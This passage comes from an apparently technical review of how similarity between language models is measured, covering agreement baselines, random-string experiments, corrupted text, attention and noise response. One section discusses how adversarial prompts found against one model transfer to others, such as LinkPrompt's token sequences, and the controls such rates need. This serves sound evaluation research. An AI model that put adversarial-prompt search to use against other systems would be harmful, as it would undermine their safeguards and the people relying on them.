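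van der Wal and colleagues also computed Cohen's kappa between runs on multiple-choice questions. At the end of training, it was about 0.5, so even a change of seed leaves a lot of disagreement. A kappa of 0.4 between models from different developers would look low on its own, but it would be close to this reference.

Kappa had been higher earlier in training, peaking at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models were only beginning to beat random guessing. The researchers suspect that all the runs initially chose the same wrong default answer. Kappa corrects for a constant preference for one letter but not for a shared rule such as "choose the option with the most common words", which picks A on one question and C on the next. An agreement score can therefore pass the mismatched-inputs test even if it reflects a very simple shared rule.

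Seed references are scarce for large models. *PolyPythias* covers models of up to 410 million parameters and mentions ten 7-billion-parameter runs whose checkpoints were not public. A study of random strings also needs to measure its own reference on those strings rather than reuse a value from ordinary text.

### A model's agreement with itself

Independent draws from the same distribution often differ. A model that draws its answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 matches itself only 30% of the time. If a second model matches the first on 28% of draws, that low rate doesn't show that the models are very different, because two models with these same probabilities would be expected to match only 30% of the time.

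Self-agreement is not a strict upper limit, because a second model that always gave the first model's favourite answer would match it 40% of the time. A fairer comparison uses both models' self-agreement:

relative agreement = match rate between models / √(self-agreement of A × self-agreement of B)

Relative agreement never exceeds 1 when the rates are exact, and it reaches 1 only if the two models have the same probabilities on every input. In the example, the second model always agrees with itself, so relative agreement is 0.40 / √(0.30 × 1) ≈ 0.73. A high value means little when self-agreement is close to chance, because two flat distributions can produce it.

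Switching off random sampling makes a model agree perfectly with itself but hides how fragile its answers are. Small changes to the input, such as adding a space, rewording an instruction or replacing one character of a random string, can test this. If model A keeps its answer on only 60% of inputs after such a change, 55% agreement with model B is not good evidence that the two models interpret the inputs differently. If A keeps its answer on nearly all inputs, replacing the whole input can test whether it is giving a constant answer, since a model that responds to the content will often change its answer.

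### The same pair on ordinary text

Showing that unusual inputs cause disagreement requires knowing how often the same two models agree on ordinary inputs. A top-1 agreement of 40% on random strings is a drop of 45 percentage points for a pair that agrees 85% of the time on prose, but only 5 points for a pair that agrees 45% of the time. This baseline also helps identify pairs with a common origin, such as a model and its fine-tuned version, which may agree unusually often on random strings but will probably do so on prose as well.

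Agreement can be lower on ordinary text. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, the average CKA between models was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least 10 solved. The two groups had similar numbers of problems (201 and 224), so sample size does not explain the gap. In mathematics, CKA was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). The paper also found that attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens, was more evenly spread on hard problems, and suggests that this makes different models' activations more alike.

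If similarity also rose on garbled text, the rise could have the same cause and would not show that the models understood the text in the same way. Testing whether learning contributed to the rise would require comparing trained and untrained networks on both kinds of input.

### Transfer rates

The transfer rate is the share of prompts found on one model, the source, that have the same effect on another, the target. Some studies instead add a single prompt to many inputs and report the share of inputs on which it works, so a rate should always state what it counts. The number means little without four further measurements:

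- No added prompt: how often the target already behaves in the chosen way.
- A random string of equal length: how often any interruption of that size has the effect.
- The found prompt with its tokens shuffled: whether the order of the tokens matters, or only which tokens are present.
- The found prompt on the source model: how well it works where the search was run.

Xu and Wang (2024) include some of these controls in *LinkPrompt*. They searched for short sequences of tokens that made classifiers based on RoBERTa-large, an older language model, answer incorrectly, then tried the sequences on other models. They counted a success only where the model had answered correctly without the added sequence, which partly covers the first control. For transfer to Llama 2, they also show the effect of random tokens, but for transfer to GPT-3.5-turbo, they report success rates between 24% and 64% across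 six tasks with no random-token baseline.

The highest of those rates, 64%, is for detecting fake news. Without the added tokens, GPT-3.5-turbo was right only 55% of the time on this task, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers. If any added text made the model guess again, about half of the initially correct answers would become wrong. Some of the 64% could also come from replies that named neither answer, since the researchers looked for the right label in the first five tokens. Random tokens might have either effect, so the rate doesn't show how much the search contributed.

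One can put transfer rates on a common scale with

rescaled transfer = (T − B) / (C − B)

where T is the rate on the target, B the rate of the best control on the target, and C the success rate on the source. The result is 0 if the found prompt does no better than the control and 1 if it works as well on the target as on the source. Suppose T is 30% and C is 80%. If random strings succeed 20% of the time, rescaled transfer is 10/60, or 0.17. If they succeed 2% of the time, it is 28/78, or 0.36.

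This is a rescaling, not a probability, so it can be negative or exceed 1. It becomes unstable when C is close to B, so the three rates should appear beside it. C should come from inputs that the search did not use, because the search selected the prompt for its success on the inputs it did use. Whether B includes the shuffled prompt also matters. If shuffling leaves the effect intact, the effect comes from the particular words rather than their order, and it may still transfer. Subtracting the shuffled rate then measures only what token order adds.

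Using the strongest baseline instead of the most convenient one can change the conclusion. *Convergence Without Understanding* tested whether a classifier that predicted which of one model's answers were correct, using that model's activations, would also work on another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% when the researchers shuffled the labels. But always guessing the more common label would have been right 62.9% of the time, which reduces the classifier's advantage from 11 percentage points to about 3.

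### Uncertainty when pairs share a model

A study of 14 models has 91 pairs, but it does not have 91 independent observations. Each model appears in 13 pairs, so one unusual model affects all 13 scores. A simple way to describe this is

score of pair (i, j) = overall average + aᵢ + aⱼ + e

where aᵢ is the tendency of model i to agree with other models and e is variation specific to the pair. With m models, the variance of the average score is

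4 × variance(a) / m + variance(e) / number of pairs

If both variances equal 1, this comes to 4/14 + 1/91 ≈ 0.30. Treating the pairs as independent gives 3/91 ≈ 0.03, so the confidence interval would be about three times too narrow. Testing the models on more inputs does not solve this, because the first term depends only on the number of models.

Standard errors often reflect only variation across inputs. For Pythia-410M, Kishino and colleagues report an average divergence of 0.11 bits per byte between the original run and seven others, with a standard error of 0.0024. This standard error measures how much the average might change with different texts, not with different training runs.

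To cover both sources of uncertainty, one can resample models and inputs together:

1. Draw m models at random from the m in the study, allowing repeats.
2. Draw the same number of inputs as in the study, again allowing repeats.
3. Compute the average score over all pairs of drawn models, leaving out pairs that match a model with itself.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

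Related models may need to be drawn together. Four of the 14 models in *Convergence Without Understanding* are Qwen-2.5 models and three are Gemma models, so drawing whole families would give a more realistic range. Prompts from the same run of a search program should also be drawn as a group. Nearest-neighbour overlap needs a different second step, because an input drawn twice becomes its own nearest neighbour in both models and inflates the score. Drawing smaller sets of inputs without repeats avoids this, but requires adjusting the width of the range for the smaller sample.

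When comparing agreement on two kinds of input, one should compute the difference for each pair of models before averaging. A model that agrees unusually often with others on both kinds then has little effect on the result. With only three or four models, resampling gives little information about models in general, so it is better to report every pair.

The table lists the baselines that different claims need.

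| Claim | Baseline it needs |
|---|---|
| Two models respond alike to the content of an input | Mismatched inputs of the same length and ending |
| Their agreement is more than a shared default | Each model's average output, and token or answer frequencies |
| Training made their activations similar | Untrained networks of the same architecture, on the same inputs and layers |
| Two models differ because of their data, size or developer | Several training runs that differ only in seed, on the same inputs |
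| Two models interpret an input differently | Each model's agreement with itself after resampling or a small change of wording |
| Unusual inputs lower agreement | The same pair of models on ordinary text |
| A found prompt transfers to another model | No added prompt, a random string of equal length, and success on the source model |
| The order of a found prompt's tokens matters | The same tokens shuffled |
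| A result applies to models outside the study | Resampling of models or model families as well as inputs |

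## What models do with random strings

The training loss does not specify how a model should respond to a random string, so any agreement between two models must have another cause. Researchers have looked for such agreement in answers to a multiple-choice question, activations and freely generated text, with very different results.

### Choosing a letter after a random string

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues wanted to know why language models so often make the same mistakes. Models might share false beliefs about the subject of a question, so the researchers designed a test with no subject matter. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each with a different string of 32 random characters, such as `gP%!mdq4k!'q=T/rp~j~LdW05[:Mkdk$`. Each prompt had a short line before the string introducing it as a random sequence, and a line after it with an instruction to choose A, B, C or D.

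They then computed Cohen's kappa between pairs of models at temperature 0, where a model always takes its most probable option, and at temperature 1, where it picks an option at random according to its probabilities. Several pairs had clearly positive kappas, the highest about 0.35, and the pattern across pairs was similar at both temperatures.

If both models used the four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean that they chose the same letter on 51% of strings instead of 25%. Sampling error can't explain this, because with 10,000 strings the kappa of two independent models would almost always lie within about 0.01 of zero. But the paper reports this for "several" pairs, not all ten that can be formed from its five models (Gemma-3-4B, two sizes of GPT-OSS and two of Qwen3). In two of the ten pairs, both models come from the same family, so a high kappa there would be weak evidence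 about language models in general.

Agreement that persists at temperature 1 suggests that the models strongly prefer one letter on many strings, even though no letter is better than another. Suppose two models favour the same letter on every string, and that letter varies evenly from string to string. Their kappa is 1 at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it falls to 0.04 if each model gives its favourite a probability of 0.4 and the other three letters 0.2 each, but only to 0.75 if each gives its favourite 0.9.

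These results come from a February 2026 preprint. In July, one of its authors, Jessica Chudnovsky, announced a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, in a post that Stanford AI Lab (2026) shared. The paper is probably the published version of the preprint, since both argue that polling several models does not reveal the truth when nobody can check the answers. Its summary covers question answering and forecasting but not random strings, so it gives no reason to revise the kappas.

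### Does the agreement come from shared inductive biases?

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the correlation comes from "shared inductive biases in model weights" rather than shared knowledge. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer one solution over another when both fit the data.

The first steps of the argument are sound. No letter is correct for a random string, so knowledge of the answer can't explain why the models agree. Fixed letter preferences can't explain a positive kappa either, since kappa already corrects for them. Only the string changes from prompt to prompt, so two models with a positive kappa must be choosing letters partly in response to the string.

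Shared random numbers could in principle produce the same effect, but the pattern was similar at temperature 0, where a model needs no random numbers. Ali found that when all questions in one pass through a test used the same random seed, a model tended to get groups of unrelated questions right or wrong together. Two models that used the same seed for each string might become correlated in a similar way.

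It is much less clear why the models respond to the strings in similar ways. The 32 characters are unlike ordinary text, but the instruction around them is plain English, and models see many multiple-choice questions in training. A fixed instruction can't raise kappa by itself, but it may determine how a model turns a string into a letter.

A string may also produce different activations inside an instruction than on its own. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared Gemma-2-9B before and after instruction tuning. On web text, the two versions had similar nearest neighbours at all depths. On prompts that contained instructions, their later layers were much less similar. The forced-choice prompt may therefore depend on behaviour that post-training added and a bare string would not trigger.

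Post-training is a plausible source of agreement because developers use similar methods and examples, and some train on the output of other developers' models. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to choose one answer where many would be equally valid. When the question was about trees, 95% of answers were "oak". Among models with public checkpoints from several stages of training, the largest shift towards the common answers came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies. However, these answers are fixed defaults, and kappa would remove the agreement they produce. The study shows that post-training can make models more alike, but not that it makes them respond alike to a particular random string.

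The models may also react to something visible in the string. The example string above contains the letter "d" three times and no "a", "b" or "c" in upper or lower case. A model that picks an option letter it has just seen would answer D. GPT-OSS models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they could adopt such a rule explicitly.

This rule alone could produce the highest kappa. Assume that the characters come from the 94 printable letters, digits and punctuation marks on a keyboard. The share of strings that contain exactly one of the capitals A to D, once or more, is

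4 × [(91/94)³² − (90/94)³²] ≈ 0.42

If two models choose that letter whenever there is exactly one, and otherwise choose independently and at random with equal probability, their kappa is 0.42. If each follows the rule on only 91% of the strings where it applies, their kappa is 0.35. A rule this simple is therefore enough to produce a kappa of 0.35, though this calculation doesn't show that the models use it.

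The phrase "inductive biases in model weights" has a broad and a narrow sense. If it includes everything that models learned from similar data, the conclusion is almost certainly true but not very specific. In the narrow sense, it means a tendency that comes from the architecture or training method regardless of the data, and the test gives no evidence for that over the alternatives. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues seem to intend the broad sense, since they also mention shared training data and post-training.

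All the explanations in this table are untested, but each has a control that could support it or rule it out.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The string contains an option letter | Strings without "a" to "d" in either case, or option labels that never occur in the strings | Kappa falls to about zero |
| Another simple cue, such as the last character | Kappa computed only among strings that share the cue | Kappa falls to about zero |
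| The instruction determines how models use the string | The same strings with several differently worded instructions | Kappa changes greatly with the wording |
| Similar post-training | The same models before post-training, compared by the probabilities they give to the four letters | Agreement appears only after post-training |
| Similar pretraining text | Models of one architecture that learned from very different text | Agreement is much lower between them |
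| Architecture alone | Untrained networks of the same architectures | Untrained networks agree about as much |

Removing option letters from the strings is the easiest of these controls and should come first. If kappa then falls to zero, there is no agreement beyond chance left for the other explanations to explain.

### Separating a letter preference from a response to content

When the options have content, moving the correct answer through all four letters can isolate a model's letter preference. Ali did this with 24 models. Gemma-2-9B was about equally accurate wherever the correct answer was placed. Llama-3.2-1B was accurate when the correct answer was A, but when it was B, C or D, the model did worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. Ali estimated that 90% of its guesses were A.

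Llama-3.2-1B was responsible for much of the letter pattern that Ali found across the 24 models. He measured the pattern's strength with an eigenvalue, a number that grows as more questions tend to be right or wrong together. The eigenvalue was 49.9 with all the models and 35.0 without Llama-3.2-1B, which is low enough for differences in overall skill and random guessing to explain. It stayed between 47.1 and 52.4 when any other single model was left out. Some weaker letter-related structure remained without Llama-3.2-1B.

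When Ali counted only questions that a model got right in all four positions, a small excess of shared errors remained, at the edge of statistical significance. It disappeared when he kept only one model from each group of close relatives, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. So even among 24 models, one unusual model or a few near-duplicates can create what looks like a general tendency. The risk is greater with five models, because each appears in four of the ten pairs. A random-string study should therefore recompute its results with each model left out in turn.

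The options after a random string are bare letters with no content to rotate among them, but the prompt can still list the letters in a different order. Reordering shows whether a model favors a particular letter, such as C, or a particular position, such as third. Kappa already corrects for both preferences if they are the same for every string. Reordering also tests whether the model's choice for a given string is stable. If it picks C under one order and A under another, its choice depends on more than the string and the letters, and another model can't be expected to match it closely.

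### Nearest neighbours among random strings

Wolfram and Schein avoided the problem of the instruction by giving models only random strings and comparing the activations. To get a baseline for ordinary text, they first ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took the last token's vector at every layer and found each text's ten nearest neighbours. They computed how much these neighbours overlapped between every layer of one model and every layer of another.

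For every pair of models, overlap on web text was highest between layers at similar relative depths, such as layers a third of the way through each model. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of ten neighbours, many of which ended with a request to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six of ten, but none of Llama's neighbours at layer 30 had been neighbours at layer 10. Both models thus seem to arrange texts by one set of features in earlier layers and by another in later layers.

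The researchers repeated the comparison with 2,048 strings of 100 random letters, digits and punctuation marks. Models still often agreed on which strings were neighbours, but layers no longer matched by depth. Early and late layers resembled one another, both within each group and between the two, while middle layers differed between models. The early and late layers tended to group strings by their last few characters. For instance, the neighbours of a string ending in "Uc" generally also ended in "Uc".

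Two models can score very high if both choose neighbours only by a string's last character. With 94 possible characters, a string shares its last character with about 22 of the other 2,047 strings, but only about one string in five shares its last two characters with any other. If two models each chose a string's ten neighbours at random from those 22, they would have between four and five in common on average, an overlap of about 0.45. The overlap expected by chance is 10/2,047, or about 0.005, so the models could score about 90 times the chance level while using only one of the string's 100 characters.

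The models agree in the sense that they give the strings the same neighbours, and a comparison with an ordinary permutation null would confirm this. But the result is very weak evidence that they represent whole strings similarly. In the early layers, the last token's vector mostly encodes the token itself, so the result follows almost directly from using that vector to represent the string. Untrained networks would probably show it too.

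Grouping strings by their endings may be more useful in the late layers, which prepare the prediction of the next token. The last few characters may be the only useful clue in a random string, since "Uc" could be the beginning of a name or part of a code. Two models that have both learned to use this clue have a real, though simple, similarity. Comparing trained and untrained networks at the same late layers would show whether training causes the grouping.

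Wolfram and Schein suggest that the middle layers respond less to superficial features and so have less structured activations on random strings. If a middle layer gives all strings nearly the same vector, a model's overlap with itself might also be low after a change to one early character. The low overlap between models in these layers therefore does not prove that they process the strings differently. A better test would give all strings the same ending and also measure each model's overlap with itself after such a change.

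The missing depth pattern also matters for studies that report only the best-matching pair of layers. On random strings, that pair could be an early layer in one model and a late layer in the other, with a high similarity that comes entirely from the last character. Comparing every pair of layers shows a difference between random strings and web text that the highest score alone may not show.

### How concentrated the predictions are

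Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, asked whether models spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary when a prompt gives them nothing to predict. His measure is

entropic deviation = 1 − H / ln V

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. It is 0 if all tokens are equally likely and 1 if one token has all the probability. He averaged it over texts of about 500 tokens that each model generated from a prompt. Three of the models were large instruction-tuned transformers, the usual architecture for language models: Gemma-2-27B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The fourth, Mamba2-2.7B, has a different architecture, known as a state space model, and no instruction tuning.

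| Prompt | Three transformers, average | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.268 | 0.540 |
| Nonsense syllables | 0.286 | 0.535 |
| Request for random output | 0.308 | 0.665 |
| A neutral opening, such as "The" | 0.312 | 0.659 |
| Empty | 0.314 | 0.704 |
| Articles, fiction and code | 0.338 | 0.670 |

The three transformers' average concentrations over the five kinds of prompt without real content were between 0.295 and 0.300. Hryszko concludes that 87–89% of the transformers' concentration on ordinary prompts is already present in their weights, and that different model families have converged on nearly the same level.

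Two models can have the same score without agreeing, because the score ignores which tokens are likely. A model that always predicted a comma and one that always predicted "the" would both score 1. The averages are also a poor measure of the response to the prompt itself. After the first few tokens, a model is mostly continuing its own text, and the prediction right after the random characters makes up only about one five-hundredth of the score.

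The transformer figures are also hard to believe. With Llama's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a score of 0.338 corresponds to an entropy of 7.8 nats, as if about 2,400 tokens were equally likely at every step. A good model's entropy should be close to its loss, which is about 1.6 nats per token for Qwen2.5-72B on web text, assuming four bytes per token.

The variation within each text is just as odd. Hryszko reports an average standard deviation of 0.44 for the transformers. A quantity between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.30 can have a standard deviation of at most √(0.30 × 0.70), or 0.46, so almost every position must have scored close to 0 or 1. This could happen if many recorded positions contained no real prediction, perhaps because the reply had already ended, and were counted as perfectly flat. A histogram of the scores at individual positions would help check this.

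Hryszko leaves open whether token frequencies in training text explain the common level. Zipf's law, by which the k-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k, allows a rough calculation. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, these frequencies have an entropic deviation of 0.31, almost the same as the transformers' average. But if the models always reverted to these frequencies, the score would be the same at every position and its standard deviation would be 0, not 0.44. The similar averages are probably a coincidence, and the study is at best weak evidence that models respond alike to random strings.

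### Different topics from near-empty prompts

The differences between model families are easy to see when models write freely. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families 36 prompts without a topic, such as "Actually," or a lone punctuation mark. They collected 16,000 texts from each model. They left out the chat template, the fixed markers that normally separate a user's message from a model's reply, so the models continued the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B then labelled the topic of each text, and the main findings held with other labelling models.

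GPT-OSS wrote about programming in 27.1% of its texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Together, those topics made up 22.7% of Qwen's texts and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama's texts were the least technical, and their most common topic was literature, at 9.1%. Religion accounted for 4.6% of DeepSeek's texts but less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou suspect were common in its training data.

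Mathematics and programming were among the top five topics in every model family. Models within a family mostly had very similar topic shares, except for DeepSeek's. The two sizes of GPT-OSS, for example, scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical topic shares (one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence).

These prompts are not random strings. "Actually," for example, is common in ordinary text, though it gives almost no indication of what should follow. For post-trained models, the missing chat template is more unusual, and it makes a large difference. With a template, the models often responded to a near-empty prompt by asking what the user wanted, so model families may seem more alike in a normal chat than when continuing a text.

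Models also differ in how much they write in response to prompts that are much closer to random strings. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built 40-token prompts by choosing the tokens whose vectors in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, were nearest to randomly drawn points. They estimated how often each of ten open models would answer with at least 20,000 tokens. The estimates were 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, 0.4% for Qwen3-14B, 1.8% for GPT-OSS-20B, 38.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which reached that length on all 200 prompts tested.

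These rates depend heavily on the kind of random prompt. When Eshra and colleagues built the prompts from the tested model's vectors instead, the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B rose from 0.9% to 54.5%. A difference between two models on one set of random prompts may therefore not hold on another.

### Why models can agree on a letter and differ in free text

Kappa leaves out each model's overall preferences, which Kwon and Zou compared using topic shares. Two models could therefore write about completely different topics on average and still both choose D whenever a string contains a "d".

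*The One-Word Census* allows a closer comparison because it also measures overall preferences. Its models gave nearly the same answers to narrow questions, while Kwon and Zou's model families preferred different topics. A model asked for a tree has little room to drift towards programming or scripture, and "oak" is probably the most typical answer in any large collection of English text. A near-empty prompt has no such obvious answer, so differences in training data have more influence.

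Free generation can also magnify small differences between models' predictions. Suppose a text has 20 points at which a model might turn to programming, after which it stays with that subject. A model with a 1% chance of turning at each point will end up writing about programming in 18% of texts, while a model with a 3% chance will do so in 46%. Their predictions at any one point are almost the same. Generating thousands of texts doesn't average out the effect, because the second model is more likely to turn to programming in every text.

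The studies also used different models and prompts, so the range of answers allowed may not be the only reason for the contrast. Researchers could test this by giving the same models the same random strings, once followed by a request for a letter and once followed by nothing, each with and without the chat template. For the free texts, they would need to check whether two models write about the same topic more often after the same string than after different strings. If they do, the models share a response to the string's content that is not a product of choosing from four letters.

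## How agreement falls as text is corrupted

Random strings have almost none of the structure of ordinary text, so agreement on them can't show which parts of that structure models normally rely on. To find out, researchers corrupt ordinary text step by step, removing the meaning of its words, their order or their spelling. Unlike random strings, corrupted text has an original, so two models may also agree because both work out what it said.

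### Removing meaning and word order

Wu and Khosla made several damaged versions of each of 750 human-written sentences. A word list contains the sentence's content words in random order, without function words such as "the" and "of". A sentence of invented words keeps the function words and the word order but replaces the content words with pseudowords of similar length and spelling. A nonword list contains only the pseudowords, shuffled. All 16 models read the same version. Wu and Khosla then used activations near the end of each model to compute RSA, the rank correlation between two models' distances among the inputs.

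| Version of the sentences | Word meaning | Sentence structure | Average RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a pseudoword | mostly kept | kept | 0.48 |
| Word lists | kept | removed | 0.38 |
| Sentences of invented words | removed | kept | 0.34 |
| Nonword lists | removed | removed | 0.31 |

Intact sentences had the highest RSA, slightly above sentences with one invented word. Removing either meaning or structure lowered RSA considerably, but removing both made little further difference. If the two losses added up, lists of nonwords, which have neither meaning nor structure, would score lower, at about 0.24.

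The remaining 0.31 is well above chance, because RSA averages about zero when the order of one model's inputs is shuffled. Surface features could still explain much of it. Wu and Khosla's procedure always replaces a given word with the same pseudoword, so if two of the original sentences mention a bicycle, their nonword lists share an item. Two models can then both represent the lists as similar just because they share tokens. Differences in list length could also raise agreement.

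A second set of sentences supports this explanation. Its lists mix words from different sentences, and the three heavily damaged versions scored closer to one another. In the earliest layers, nonword lists scored at least as high as real sentences. Running untrained networks on the same lists would show how much of the agreement comes from surface features alone.

### Damaging the text for only one model

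In another experiment, Wu and Khosla gave one model intact sentences and the second model an altered version. RSA was 0.47 when both models read the intact sentences. It fell to 0.44 when the second model read paraphrases, 0.22 when it read the same words in scrambled order, and 0.21 when it read word lists.

When only one model receives corrupted text, representational similarity analysis (RSA) does not measure whether the two models respond to corruption in the same way. Suppose two models group intact sentences by topic but scrambled ones by their first word. RSA is high if both receive the scrambled sentences but close to zero if only one does, even though scrambling affects both models in the same way. And if one model ignores word order, scrambling only its input leaves RSA unchanged, however differently the other model would have responded to the scrambled text.

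Giving the damaged text to only one model measures whether the damaged sentences keep the originals' relations to each other, not whether the two models agree about the damaged text. The result depends heavily on how stable that model is. If model B's distances among scrambled sentences correlated at only about 0.5 with its distances among the originals, this instability alone could explain the fall from 0.47 to 0.22.

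Both experiments included word lists, and RSA was 0.38 when both models read them and 0.21 when only one did. The experiments used different sentences, and Wu and Khosla caution that absolute scores may not be comparable between them. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect if corrupting text changes different models' activations in partly similar ways.

Altering one model's input better shows which properties of a sentence the shared arrangement reflects. Swapping the roles in "The president advised the doctor" barely changed RSA. Changing negation, for example by replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" with "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. The effect of scrambling depended on depth. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals almost as well as intact ones did, and better than paraphrases, so early layers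 seem to reflect which words are present more than their order.

### Which tokens the models use

Agreement can also concern how a model processes a text. Transformers pass information between tokens through attention heads, units that each decide how much a position draws on every earlier token. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, reduce all of this to one number per token:

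marginal attention of token s ∝ Σ over heads h and positions t of w_h(s) × A_h(s, t)

A_h(s, t) is the share of position t's attention that goes to token s in head h, and w_h(s) is the size of the vector that the head passes on from that token. The values are rescaled to sum to one over the text, so they measure how much the model as a whole draws on each token.

To compare models with different tokenizers, the researchers assigned each token's value to the characters it covers. They converted the values to ranks, removed the average effect of position in the text, and correlated the results. Across 67 open models and 850 natural documents, the average correlation between two models was 0.76, compared with 0.01 when the models were given different documents. Copies of Pythia-410M trained with different seeds reached 0.90. On artificial text (a repeated sentence, random DNA letters and rows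 of random symbols), the average over all pairs of models was 0.41.

Maiorca and colleagues also scrambled ordinary documents and compared models that share a tokenizer. They used a simpler version of the measure, with every w_h(s) set to 1. In the Pythia group, agreement was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 on shuffled words and 0.60 on random token ids. Agreement on shuffled characters was between 0.60 and 0.72.

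Each text was limited to 2,048 tokens, and scrambled text has fewer characters per token, so the scores for scrambled text cover shorter passages. The paper therefore treats the size of the drops in agreement beyond shuffled words as provisional, but not the finding that agreement is higher on real text than on shuffled words.

The Pythia models share an architecture, a tokenizer and their training text, which could explain their seemingly high agreement of 0.60 on random token ids. Fixed preferences for certain tokens could also produce it. If every Pythia model gives more attention to line breaks than to commas, whatever the context, the models will agree on any sequence that contains both. Comparing different documents doesn't rule this out, because the line breaks and commas are in different places in each document. A better control would subtract each token's average attention over many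 random sequences and check whether the models still agree.

### Similar rates of degradation

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, increased the damage gradually. They tested 18 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 1,000 sentences. Word dropout deleted each word with a probability that rose from 0 to 0.5. Character noise replaced each character with a random one at the same rates. At every level, the researchers compared each model's next-token distribution for the corrupted sentence with its distribution for the clean one:

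retained agreement = 1 − JS(clean, corrupted)

"Agreement" here means a model's agreement with itself. To measure how closely the models' curves matched, Tao and colleagues divided the standard deviation across models by the mean at each noise level, then averaged over levels. The average spread was 2.0% for word dropout and 4.8% for character noise.

The percentages are small partly because JS divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, so retained agreement never falls below 0.31. With 10% of characters replaced, the models' divergences ranged from 0.24 to 0.36. Their standard deviation was about 13% of the average divergence but only about 5% of the average retained agreement. When the researchers divided each model's divergence by the level at which it stopped rising, the spread was 5.7% for word dropout and 7.0% for character noise, so word dropout still affected the models more uniformly, but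 by a smaller margin.

Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenizers. Deleting a word removes only its tokens, but replacing a character can make a tokenizer split the whole word differently, and the new split varies between tokenizers. At 10% noise, one replaced character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while one deleted word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

The best evidence that tokenizers explain the differences between models comes from sentence embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector for search or comparison. The spread under character noise was 14.2% across nine of these models, but only 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups that shared a tokenizer. The explanation is less convincing for language models that predict text. Seven of the 18 are Qwen2.5 models, which share a tokenizer, yet their divergences at 10% character noise cover about four fifths of the range across all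 18.

Models with identical degradation curves can still give different outputs. The table shows two examples with a three-token vocabulary. In both, corruption changes each model's distribution by exactly the same JS divergence.

| Model 1, clean → corrupted | Model 2, clean → corrupted | JS within each model | JS between models, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) → (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) → (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.31 | 0 → 0.31 |
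| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) → (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) → (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.31 | 0.31 → 0 |

In the first row, the models agree perfectly on clean text but favour different tokens once it is corrupted. In the second, models that differ on clean text make identical predictions once it is corrupted. Tao and colleagues' curves would look the same in both cases.

The curves limit how much two models can disagree only when the divergences are small. The square root of JS is a distance, so if two models agree perfectly on a clean sentence, the distance between them on the corrupted one is at most the sum of the distances each has moved from its clean prediction. At the average divergence under 10% character noise, this sum is 2 × √0.29 ≈ 1.08. The largest possible distance is √0.69 ≈ 0.83, so the two models could still disagree completely.

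Models can also become both more robust and less alike. After further training on text with character noise, the average divergence at the 10% level fell from 0.30 to 0.17, but the spread between models rose from 4.9% to about 12%.

### Similar predictions and similar sensitivities

Maiorca and colleagues prove a theorem that might partly explain why agreement persists on corrupted text. It concerns the input-output Jacobian, which describes how a model's output responds to tiny changes in its input.

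A model represents each input token by a vector called an embedding. Its output at each position is a list of logits, the scores that it converts into next-token probabilities. The Jacobian block J(s, t) contains the derivatives of the logits at position t with respect to the embedding of token s. Adding up the sizes of these blocks gives the token's marginal influence:

marginal influence of token s ∝ Σ over positions t of ‖J(s, t)‖

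These values are also rescaled to sum to one. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, marginal influence and marginal attention were related but not interchangeable, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. The link doesn't depend on attention heads, since Mamba models have none and their marginal influence still matched the other models' average marginal attention almost as well as Qwen's did (0.42 to 0.47, against 0.50).

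The theorem states that two models have similar marginal influence on a text if four conditions hold:

- Close logits: the models' logits differ by at most δ on the text, and also after any shift of a single embedding by less than a distance R.
- Smoothness: a shift of length r changes each Jacobian block by at most M × r.
- Dependence on the latest token: the block that links a prediction to the token just before it always exceeds some fixed positive size.
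- Decay with distance: the total influence of tokens at least k positions back tends to zero as k grows, within a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the text.

The core of the proof resembles a fact about curves. If two smooth curves stay within δ of each other over an interval, their slopes can't differ by much, or the curves would soon separate. When an embedding moves a distance r, following the slope predicts each model's new logits with an error of at most ½Mr². The gap between the models is at most δ at both ends of the move, so their slopes in that direction differ by at most

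η = 2δ/r + Mr

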